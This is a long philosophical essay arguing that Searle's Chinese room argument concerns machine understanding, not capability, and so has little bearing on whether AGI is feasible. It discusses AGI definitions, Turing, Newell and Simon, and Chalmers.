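# Does the Chinese room argument bear on whether artificial general intelligence is feasible in the foreseeable future?

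## What is the Chinese room argument, and what is artificial general intelligence?

The Chinese room argument is meant to show that running a computer program is never enough, by itself, to give a machine an understanding of language or any other mental state. The philosopher John Searle published it in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) and was still restating it thirty years later.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Several companies say they aim to build one. Searle's conclusion that a computer cannot understand anything gives reason to doubt that a computer could be generally intelligent only if general intelligence requires understanding, and his argument does not include that premise.

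The idea behind the room predates Searle's argument. In the *Monadology*, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked readers to picture a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, where a visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. In "The Game", a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich under the name A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists both among the argument's forerunners.

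### The man in the room

Searle had in mind the kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s. These programs answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories didn't state. For example, suppose a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, a human reader will answer no. If instead the man is delighted with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, the reader will answer yes. Schank's programs could do the same because they stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants, which Schank called a script.

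Enthusiasts concluded from this that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle added in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank himself. But Schank came close to the first claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him writing in 1978 that one of his programs "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge".

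Searle tested a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says all minds do. So he imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and is not confident he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside hand him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which connect it to the first two and tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to which shapes he has received. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone, which is all that "formal" means here.

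The three batches correspond to the parts of Schank's program, but the man doesn't know this or the names that the people outside use. They call the first batch "the script," the second "the story" and the third "the questions." They call what he hands back "the answers" and the rules in English "the program."

Searle then supposes that the programmers become so good at writing rules, and he at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good to a reader, but he understands the English stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. When he answers in Chinese, he is doing what a computer does when it runs the program. Searle argued that the computer has nothing he lacks, so if following the program does not make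 him understand Chinese, it does not make the computer understand it either.

Searle was more cautious about the second claim than the first. He thought it incredible that understanding English should consist of more of the same symbol-matching, and said nobody had given any reason to believe it, but he admitted that he had not shown it to be false. He also wrote that the details of Schank's work did not matter, because the same reasoning would apply to any computer simulation of human mental life.

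### Syntax, semantics and the 1990 version

Ten years later Searle retold the story for a general audience. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), an article in *Scientific American*, the man has baskets of symbols and a rule book, and he unknowingly tells his questioners that his favourite colour is blue but that he also likes green. This time Searle laid the argument out as three premises, which he called axioms, and a conclusion:

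- Axiom 1: A computer program is purely formal, which is to say that it consists of syntax.
- Axiom 2: The thoughts in a human mind have content, or semantics.
- Axiom 3: Syntax alone does not amount to semantics and is not sufficient for it.
- Conclusion: Programs do not amount to minds and are not sufficient for them.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, while semantics is what the symbols mean. The man in the room can tell the Chinese word for hamburger from other words by its shape, and he can look up what to write when it appears after some other shape. This is syntax, and he may do it flawlessly, but he does not know that the word stands for a kind of food. In Searle's phrasing, all he knows about the Chinese is that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

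A third term, intentionality, is the property of being about something, and it applies primarily to minds. The belief that the hamburger was burned and the wish for another one both have intentionality because they are about hamburgers. A vague anxiety with no object has none. Despite the name, intending to do something is only one example of an intentional state. Searle held that the symbols in a computer have no intentionality of their own, and are about hamburgers only because the people who write the program and read the output interpret them that way.

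The first axiom describes a program as a set of rules for manipulating symbols, which makes no use of what the symbols stand for and can run on any hardware able to carry it out. The second is a reminder of something Searle considered obvious, that thoughts have content. The argument depends mostly on the third, which he used the room to demonstrate. In a further example, he supposed that the man gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as moves in a chess game, while somebody watching through the window reads them as stock market predictions. The man shuffles the symbols in exactly the same way in each case. Searle concluded that the rules do not determine whether the symbols are about Chinese conversation, chess or shares.

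Searle also wrote that the third axiom is, at one level, true by definition, which is in slight tension with the idea that the room demonstrates it. If "syntax" simply means symbols considered apart from meaning, then the axiom is true, but it remains open whether a running computer has only syntax in that sense. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, writing in the same issue of the magazine, objected that he was assuming what he had to prove, and much of the later criticism focuses on the same point.

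Searle concluded that programs are not sufficient for minds, meaning that running a program does not guarantee a mind, whatever the program. He did not claim that anything running a program must lack a mind. His fourth axiom was that brains cause minds, and he inferred from this that any other system able to cause minds would need causal powers at least equal to those of brains. He thought a program alone could not supply those powers, but he left open whether some other material might.

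Searle meant the conclusion to cover neural networks as well as the rule-based programs of Schank's day. This matters now because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, are neural networks trained to predict text. Searle replaced the room with a gymnasium full of English speakers who know no Chinese, each doing the work of one node in a network. He saw no way for the whole gym to learn what any Chinese word means. He also argued more generally that, mathematically, a single machine working step by step can carry out any computation that many units perform in parallel, so if the man in the room gains no understanding by computing, neither does the parallel arrangement.

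### Two uses of "strong AI"

Searle aimed the argument at what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands. He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for instance because they let psychologists state a hypothesis precisely and test it.

With strong AI defined this way, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese that gives any system running it an understanding of Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false.

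Ray Kurzweil and other writers on the future of technology later used "strong AI" differently, to mean machine intelligence that equals or surpasses human intelligence, which is AGI. The two meanings are easy to confuse. For example, *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google DeepMind*, a news article in The Decoder, says Searle suggested that AGI should include systems with consciousness. Searle did not suggest this in his 1980 paper, which appeared seventeen years before the first known use of the term AGI. The mistake is understandable, because the article was summarising *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which lists Searle's strong AI among nine existing attempts to define AGI or something near it.

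Strong AI, in Searle's sense, concerns whether a machine literally understands, not how much it can do. Schank's programs handled very simple stories, and nobody would have mistaken them for a general intelligence, but to say that they literally understood those stories was to assert strong AI. A machine could also outperform people at everything and still, in Searle's view, understand nothing.

### What counts as AGI

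Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can use general knowledge in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human. Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001, as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts this history. The early definitions included conditions beyond performance. Gubrud's mentions the brain's complexity, and the one in Goertzel's book requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". Most later definitions omit such conditions.

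OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In August 2026, its home page described AGI more loosely as "a system that can solve human-level problems". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of a commercial definition, not meant as a test of a mind, in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under that agreement, OpenAI reaches AGI only when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

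Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed six principles for a good definition of AGI. The first is to focus on capabilities, or what a system can accomplish, rather than the processes it uses. They concluded that an AGI need not be conscious, or think or understand in a human-like way. They set aside Searle's strong AI as impractical for defining AGI because scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious. In a footnote, they allowed that research into the inner workings of neural networks might one day make it possible to measure processes, and that future definitions might use such measures.

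Their own scheme grades a system by how well it performs on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They thought "Competent" came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. In September 2023, they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the "Emerging" level.

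In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. They took ten broad abilities from it, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gave each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote in October 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. They chose narrow tests so that a strong ability could not mask a missing one, but a system still passes or fails each test by what it does.

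Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten headings, though different ones, and compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They too measure what a system accomplishes and stay neutral about how it does so.

These definitions disagree in ways that could matter a good deal when someone announces AGI. OpenAI's charter requires autonomy, while the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues leaves it out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that the Hendrycks approach also does not settle whether performance on request is enough. One definition requires the ability to do most paid work, and another requires an even profile of abilities with no gaps. These disagreements are about which performances count and how good they have to be. None of the definitions requires the machine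 to grasp the meaning of its symbols as a speaker does.

### Two senses of "understand"

The word "understand" does appear in the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe reading comprehension as the ability to understand connected discourse, and a system earns marks for it by answering questions about a text correctly. Searle's man would also earn those marks on Chinese texts if speed didn't count, yet Searle holds that he understands no Chinese, so Searle means something by "understand" that the tests don't measure.

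Understanding in Searle's sense means grasping what symbols mean, as a speaker of a language does. Searle accepted that it comes in degrees, since he understood stories fully in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He also accepted that people speak loosely of an automatic door "knowing" when to open, but he drew no conclusion from this, because people readily extend their own purposes to their tools. He had no objection to the claim that Schank's computer understood stories only in the way the door understands its photoelectric cell. But in the literal sense, he wrote, the computer's understanding was zero, rather than partial like his understanding of German.

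Functional understanding is internal structure that tracks how a subject works and lets a system answer new questions about it, whether or not the system has conscious experience. A system with a functional understanding of restaurants would represent the fact that people who storm out over ruined food usually haven't eaten it, and could apply that fact to a new story about cold soup. Schank's script was a small, hand-built piece of such structure. Researchers can look for functional understanding by asking the system unfamiliar questions, and sometimes by examining its internal workings, but there is no agreed test for the kind of understanding Searle had in mind.

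Philosophers disagree about whether these are two different things. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, would say that having enough of the second kind amounts to having the first. Searle rejected this, and over the years he increasingly tied understanding to consciousness. By 2010 he was describing the room as proof that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift, and that someone who rejects the link could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness.

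## Does the argument set a limit on what machines can do?

Searle thought a machine could perform well without understanding. He stipulated that the man in the room gives perfect answers in Chinese, and his argument depends on this. If the answers were poor, nobody would be tempted to think the man understood Chinese, and Searle would have had nothing to refute.

### What Searle conceded about behaviour

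In the 1980 paper, Searle wrote that he had no objection to weak AI, "at least as far as this article is concerned", which could mean that he was saving his objections for later. Weak AI is also a modest claim, and someone could accept it while doubting that a computer will ever match a person.

Searle went further in other passages. Near the end of the paper he wrote that a system could match human abilities in some area while lacking intentionality altogether, and called this "both conceptually and empirically possible". His example was his desk adding machine, which calculates without knowing what a number is. He meant the room to extend the point to a native speaker's command of Chinese.

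He said much the same about robots. In one objection he answered, a robot's computer simulates every synapse of a human brain, and its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Searle agreed that people would find it irresistible to credit this robot with a mind if they knew nothing more about it. If they then learned that a man inside was matching symbols by rule, he said, they would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", but he never suggested that it would be unable to follow a conversation.

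Two years later, reviewing an anthology by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett in The New York Review of Books, Searle called it a fallacy to think that some human experiences are too special for a computer to simulate. A programmer can make a computer print "I am depressed" as easily as "3 x 3 = 9". Printing a sentence is a very simple sort of simulation, but Searle made a much stronger claim in a lecture titled *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990). He said that a digital computer could obviously simulate the operations of the brain, because he took the Church-Turing thesis to imply that a computer can simulate anything that someone can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. In this lecture he used "weak AI" to mean the view that computers can simulate brain and mental processes, which goes well beyond calling them useful tools.

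The concession shows that Searle was not relying on any limit to what computers can do. On this point he was close to his opponents the Churchlands. They wrote in Scientific American (1990) that a standard computer with the right program, and enough memory and time, can produce any pattern of responses that follows rules. They inferred that it should be able to pass the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. But the concession does not prove that computers can match people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland denies that the Church-Turing thesis implies they can, because the brain might have basic operations that nobody could carry out by following step-by-step instructions.

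Searle often compared simulated thought to a simulated fire, which burns nothing down, or a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. The comparison does not show that simulated intelligence would be equally ineffective. A simulated fire gives off none of the heat people want from a fire, but the people outside the room do get the answers in Chinese that they want.

### The 1999 review of Kurzweil

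In April 1999 Searle reviewed Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil predicted that computers would soon be vastly more intelligent than people, and that within a few decades sensible people would copy their minds onto better hardware. Searle made fun of much of this, but he assumed for the sake of argument that computers would achieve everything Kurzweil claimed, because he thought such successes were irrelevant to whether a machine is conscious or understands anything.

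Kurzweil's favourite evidence was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to Searle, it examined 200 million positions a second and typically looked twelve moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It scored each final position on about 8,000 factors, then worked backwards from the scores to choose a move. Searle imagined a man who knows no chess doing the same job in a locked room, using a rule book and symbols that, unknown to him, represent board positions. If the rules are good enough, the man wins but still understands nothing about chess.

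Unlike the Chinese room, this "chess room" had a real counterpart in Deep Blue, which had won and, in Searle's view, did not know that it was playing chess. So he believed that a machine had already outperformed every human being in at least one narrow skill without any understanding.

The review also distinguishes two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, Searle is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks and can use them to solve problems. Computers have no intelligence in this sense. In the other sense, which he called observer-relative, people call a machine intelligent because it gets good results for them. Searle thought it "perfectly legitimate" to say in this sense that the chess computer was more intelligent than Kasparov. He used the distinction again in his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

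OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Hendrycks and colleagues all define AGI by a machine's results, so they use "intelligence" in the observer-relative sense. Searle would probably have objected to the word, since he thought "simulated cognition" would have been a better name for the field. But a machine that met all three definitions would be consistent with his argument.

Searle did deny that greater computing power brings a conscious machine any closer. But he saw no objection in principle to artificial hardware that causes consciousness through a chemistry other than that of neurons. He had said from the start that machines can think, since the brain is a machine and it thinks. When critics told him in 1980 that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal powers understanding requires, he objected only that this abandoned the claim he was attacking, that the program itself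 produces understanding. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), itself a critique of the idea that minds are computations, also stresses that Searle accepted that machines could have mental states.

### From "programs are not sufficient" to "AGI is infeasible"

*The Start Button Problem* (2025), a paper on human responsibility for what AI systems do, also separates Searle's target from AGI. To get from Searle's conclusion to the claim that AGI is infeasible, one has to add two premises:

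1. Searle's conclusion: running a program is never sufficient for understanding.
2. The hardware premise: no machine that anyone can build will get understanding from anything besides its program, such as its materials or its links to the world.
3. Therefore, no machine that anyone can build will understand.
4. The necessity premise: general intelligent behaviour requires understanding.
5. Therefore, no machine that anyone can build will show general intelligent behaviour.

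The reasoning is valid, but Searle argued only for the first line.

The hardware premise is easy to overlook because "not sufficient" can sound like "incompatible". Having a pulse is not sufficient for speaking Chinese, but every speaker of Chinese has one. Similarly, a computer running a program is also a physical object with electrical properties, and it may have cameras and motors. In a 1982 New York Review of Books piece, Searle wrote that the electrical properties of the PDP-10, a computer of the period, might reproduce some of the brain's power to produce mental states, and that nobody could rule this out in advance.

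In the 1999 review, Searle called it "out of the question, for purely neurobiological reasons" that his computer was conscious, though he admitted that he could not prove this. His confidence came from his beliefs about how brains work. The Chinese room argument could not justify it, because the argument concerns only what a program contributes.

Searle also used the room to argue that links to the world would not give a computer understanding. He imagined the man inside a robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from a camera and some of those he returns move the robot's arms. The man knows none of this and still learns no Chinese. Whether the right causal connections could give the robot's symbols a meaning is one of the main disputes between Searle and his critics. Anyone who needs the hardware premise has to win that dispute as well.

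A supporter of the premise could limit it to the kinds of computer that companies now build. The narrower premise is easier to defend, and it might be enough for a claim about the foreseeable future. But the conclusion would also be weaker, because it would allow AGI on some other kind of hardware once somebody had worked out what brains have that present computers lack.

The word "understanding" must also keep the same meaning throughout the argument. Searle's conclusion uses it in his own sense, but the necessity premise sounds most plausible when it means functional understanding, since a machine with no internal record of how restaurants work will presumably get questions about restaurants wrong. Searle did not show that programs lack functional understanding, so the argument fails if it combines his conclusion with that reading of the premise.

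Some writers defend the necessity premise in its own right, and others argue for a limit without it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for instance, argues that AGI is impossible. One opposing argument it addresses is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do anything a brain does. In his 1990 lecture, Searle agrees with the opposing side that a computer can simulate a brain.

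### The necessity premise conflicts with the room

If the necessity premise holds for conversation in Chinese on any subject, then anything that converses in Chinese as well as a native speaker must understand Chinese. That cannot be true if the man in the room converses that well and, as Searle insists, neither he nor the room as a whole understands a word.

If unlimited competence requires understanding, then a room that works as Searle described is impossible. Either no rule book could produce such good answers, or something in the room understands Chinese. Someone who cites the room as a reason to think AGI infeasible is therefore relying on an imaginary example of unlimited competence without understanding, which they say cannot exist.

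Limiting what the room can do doesn't avoid the conflict, because Searle meant his conclusion to cover every possible program, and a room that works only for restaurant stories doesn't illustrate that. Schank's programs answered questions about simple stories, and perhaps a rule book could do the same without understanding but fail at open-ended conversation. The philosopher David Cole, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, complained that Searle never specified the conversation properly. Cole wanted to include questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Searle's conclusion also covers programs that could handle such questions.

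The premise could also be weakened to cover only machines that people could really build. The room might then be possible only in the sense that its description contains no contradiction, while any real machine would need understanding to perform as well. This position is consistent, but the room no longer supports the premise. Defenders of the premise would have to explain why a real machine needs understanding when the imaginary one doesn't. The obvious candidates are the size of the rule book and the time it takes to follow.

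Unless the premise is weakened, either it or another claim has to be given up. The simplest choice is to give up the premise, as Searle in effect did. This leaves everything he argued for intact, but the argument then has no bearing on whether AGI is feasible.

Dropping the premise also raises a puzzle about evolution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, understanding would give no advantage, and it would be hard to see why it evolved. The puzzle does not rule out dropping the premise, because selection can act only on the variants that happen to arise. Brains may use understanding to produce flexible behaviour even if other machinery could produce it differently, much as animals move on legs although wheels also work.

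Someone who wants to keep the premise can instead treat the room as hypothetical. A person can say "even if a program gave perfect answers, that would not show that it understood" without claiming that such a program exists. The axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics then needs a separate defence. Searle offered one in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, where he called it a "simple logical truth".

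Without the thought experiment, however, the axiom loses its best-known support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that the thought experiment is usually read as support for the axiom. A reader who doubts that a running computer has only syntax is then left with little more than an assertion that it does, and the Churchlands' complaint that Searle assumed what he had to prove becomes harder to answer.

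If a machine could do everything people do, Searle could reply that it was still only shuffling symbols. Anyone who holds that general intelligent behaviour requires understanding could not say this, because by their own premise the machine would have to understand. They would have to admit that programs can understand after all, that the hardware had supplied what the program lacked, or that their premise was false. So they are committed to predicting that machines of the present kind will keep falling short of people in some way, and test results can count against that prediction.

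The remaining option is to accept both the premise and the room but reject Searle's conclusion. On this view, the perfect answers show that something in the room does understand Chinese, perhaps the whole system of man, rules and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kurzweil as holding that a system with the apparent ability to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". Those who take this view have to explain what understands Chinese when the only person in the room does not understand it. If they are right, AGI may well require understanding, but that is no obstacle, because the right program would provide it.

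### Why the argument carries no date

Searle's premises do not refer to a program's speed, memory, training method or date. In 1980 he wrote that his reasoning applied equally to ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s, and to any other program that simulates human mental life. If his reasoning is right about ELIZA, it is also right about every later program of this kind, including those not yet written.

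To change a forecast, evidence has to be more likely if AGI comes early than if it comes late, or the other way round. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Take two hypotheses, that AGI arrives by 2030 and that it does not arrive before 2060. For any piece of evidence E:

new odds = old odds × P(E if AGI by 2030) ÷ P(E if no AGI before 2060)

Let E be Searle's conclusion that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. E concerns what goes on in a machine besides its performance, so on its own it is equally probable under both hypotheses and leaves their odds unchanged. Someone who thought the later date twice as likely as the earlier one should still think so even if Searle's argument convinces them completely.

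Adding the hardware and necessity premises lowers the chance of AGI by the same proportion at every date. Suppose someone gives the full five-line argument a 20% chance of being sound, and would put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 50% if it is unsound. Their overall estimate should be 40%, and an estimate of 80% by 2060 would likewise fall to 64%. The size of the reduction depends on how much they trust the added premises, which the Chinese room thought experiment does not support.

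In a 1999 New York Review of Books article, Searle wrote that scientists had very little idea how the brain causes consciousness, and that until they knew, they were most unlikely to produce it in nonbiological materials. Someone who also accepts the necessity premise could base a forecast about the timing of artificial general intelligence on this claim. The forecast would be about the progress of neuroscience, so it would have to change as the field advanced.

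Searle's view that a chess computer would understand nothing played no part in his prediction of how well it would play. In 1982, two years after he published the Chinese room argument, he found it odd that programmers had been so slow to beat the best players and assumed that they soon would. He reasoned that chess is trivial in game theory because both players can see everything about the position. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

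### Could a lack of understanding make AGI harder?

A more modest claim is that AGI without understanding is possible but harder to build, because a machine that does not understand needs more computing power or data to get the same results. This is consistent with the thought experiment, since the room could be possible and still need a lot of computing power or data. Deep Blue looks like a good example. By Searle's figures, it examined 200 million positions every second, while a good human player considers a few hundred at most. If, as has been suggested, evolution produced flexible behaviour in brains through understanding, that would also support this claim.

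The chess comparison does not show that understanding made the difference, because Kasparov differed from Deep Blue in many other ways, including how he had learned the game. To show that, researchers would need to compare systems that differed only in whether they understood, but they have no agreed test for understanding in Searle's sense.

Searle's view also implies that no program understands anything, from ELIZA and Deep Blue to the language models that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, write computer programs and pass professional exams. If none of them understands anything, their lack of understanding cannot explain why later programs can do so much more than earlier ones, or indicate how much future programs will do.

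To get good evidence for the modest claim, someone would first have to name a kind of task that should require understanding, and explain why. Machines would then have to fail to improve on those tasks while more computing power, more data and better training improved their performance on others. The evidence would be stronger if the difficulty disappeared when engineers added whatever was supposed to supply understanding, such as a body with senses or a different kind of hardware, but not when they put the same effort into something else.

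The size of the handicap would also matter. In 1999 Searle described computing power per dollar as doubling every two years. At that rate, needing ten times as much computing would delay an affordable machine by less than seven years. A handicap that multiplied with each new subject the machine had to master could delay AGI indefinitely.

Researchers can test whether functional understanding helps by checking whether systems with more of it cope better with unfamiliar questions. If they do, a machine without it would be at a disadvantage. Searle's argument does not show that programs cannot have functional understanding, so that claim would need a separate argument.

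## Why do many AI researchers set the argument aside?

Many AI researchers see no need to refute Searle because they want machines that can do certain things, and Searle granted that a machine might do them without understanding anything. Some of them also think he was wrong about understanding, but their projects do not depend on whether he was.

### Turing's change of question

Alan Turing took this attitude thirty years before Searle's paper. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" and drops it almost at once. Turing wrote that answering it from the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd.

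Turing considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

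The machine Turing had in mind worked much like the man in Searle's room. Turing explained digital computers by describing a "human computer", a person who calculates on an unlimited supply of paper and must follow a book of fixed rules exactly.

Turing also answered an objection close to Searle's. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that the most extreme form of this view implies that no one can know that other people think, since you could be sure only by being the other person. He said people avoid this problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

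He then imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing noted that examiners use such questions to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering this way.

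Searle's argument does threaten this part of Turing's reply. The man in the room would pass an oral examination in Chinese, so if Searle is right, passing one does not prove understanding. Searle also has an answer to the point about other minds, because he puts himself in the machine's place and reports that he understands nothing. (Many critics deny that the man's place is the machine's place.)

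Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but he said that nobody had to solve the mystery before finding out how well a machine could play the imitation game. His test therefore did not need to prove anything about consciousness. Searle gave no reason to disagree, since he stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

Turing also noticed that people are seldom impressed by a machine's ability once someone describes how it works. Because the method must be mechanical, they think it is "really rather base". Searle expected people to react the same way to his robot with a man inside, but he thought they would be right to change their minds.

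Searle agreed with Turing that whether a machine can think depends on definitions. He told Almond (2009) in an interview that the answer depends on what one means by "computer" and "think". He then took thinking to mean conscious thought, and Turing had chosen not to pursue whether machines can think in that sense.

### "General intelligent action"

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed a testable claim about behaviour, the physical symbol system hypothesis, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. According to this hypothesis, machines of a certain kind have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

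A physical symbol system is a machine that can combine physical patterns, called symbols, into larger structures, and can create, modify, copy and destroy those structures. General-purpose computers come close to meeting this definition. Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that anything showing general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be such a system. They used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence.

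Allen Newell and Herbert Simon defined general intelligent action as behaviour with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system must act in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. They did not require it to know what its symbols mean in the way a speaker does.

Newell and Simon's account includes a form of meaning. An expression "designates" an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Searle's robot could meet this condition, because the symbols from its camera could make its arms reach for a cup when a cup is there, even though the man inside would know nothing about cups. Newell and Simon could therefore say that the robot's symbols designate things, while Searle could accept every fact about the robot and still deny that designation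 amounts to semantics.

Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis, that symbol manipulation is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, to the cell doctrine in biology and plate tectonics in geology. They accepted that it might be false, but said that only evidence about the natural world could count for or against it. A generally intelligent system that did not work by manipulating symbols would show that symbol manipulation is not necessary. Repeated failure to get general intelligence from larger and better-organised symbol systems would be evidence that it is not sufficient. Searle's conclusion provides neither kind of evidence, because a machine could meet their definition of general intelligent action and still lack understanding in his sense.

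Simon and Newell were sometimes less careful. In 1957 Simon declared that machines "that think, that learn and create" already existed. He and Newell also claimed to have solved the mind-body problem with the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems. Searle's argument applies to claims like these, but the hypothesis doesn't rely on them.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in the 2021 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, "We are interested in programs that behave intelligently." They think programmers can build in particular aspects of consciousness, such as attention and self-awareness. Making a machine conscious in exactly the way humans are would be an additional project, and "not one that we are equipped to take on".

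Turing called the question of whether machines can think meaningless. Many AI researchers do not go that far, but they leave the question to others, which makes sense as long as they can build programs that behave intelligently without answering it. If a program had to be conscious to behave intelligently, they would have to work on consciousness too, even if they were not equipped to, but Searle did not argue that intelligent behaviour requires consciousness.

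### Chalmers and the world-changing machine

The philosopher David Chalmers takes consciousness very seriously and has some sympathy with the view that it is not physical. He nevertheless set Searle's objection aside when he considered whether machines would come to surpass people. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued for human-level AI roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
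2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, unless something such as a disaster or a ban intervenes, there will be human-level AI before long.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2100.

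Searle accepted that the brain is a machine and that a computer could in principle simulate it. He objected to the third step because he denied that the emulation would have a mind. Chalmers answered by stipulating that "intelligence" in this argument refers only to behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. The third step then follows from the meaning of "emulate". He thought the conclusion still mattered because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would have "a transformative impact on the rest of the world" whether or not they were conscious.

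Redefining intelligence doesn't answer every critic of AI. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose had objected to the second step, arguing that no computational machine could ever emulate human thinking. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be a conventional computer, and that engineers could exploit whatever other physical processes the brain turned out to use. He admitted that the argument might fail if nonphysical processes helped to produce behaviour and nobody could reproduce them, though he saw little evidence for this.

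Chalmers showed that his argument works even if someone refuses to call such a machine intelligent. It needs only an ability that is useful for building systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that tends to improve with the first, such as a kind of reasoning. If people build a machine that programs better than they do, and it builds a better one, and so on, then the machines' reasoning may improve rapidly too.

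Chalmers also believes that Searle is wrong. He thinks anything that duplicates the brain's computational structure, as well as its outputs, will have a mind. When the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that AI might leave out understanding, Chalmers wrote, in a reply to commentators also called *The Singularity*, that one could equate intelligence with understanding and his own argument would still hold. This would not persuade Searle, because an emulated brain has human-level understanding only if the right computational structure is enough for understanding, and Searle argued that it is not. Chalmers can avoid that dispute only by measuring intelligence by behaviour.

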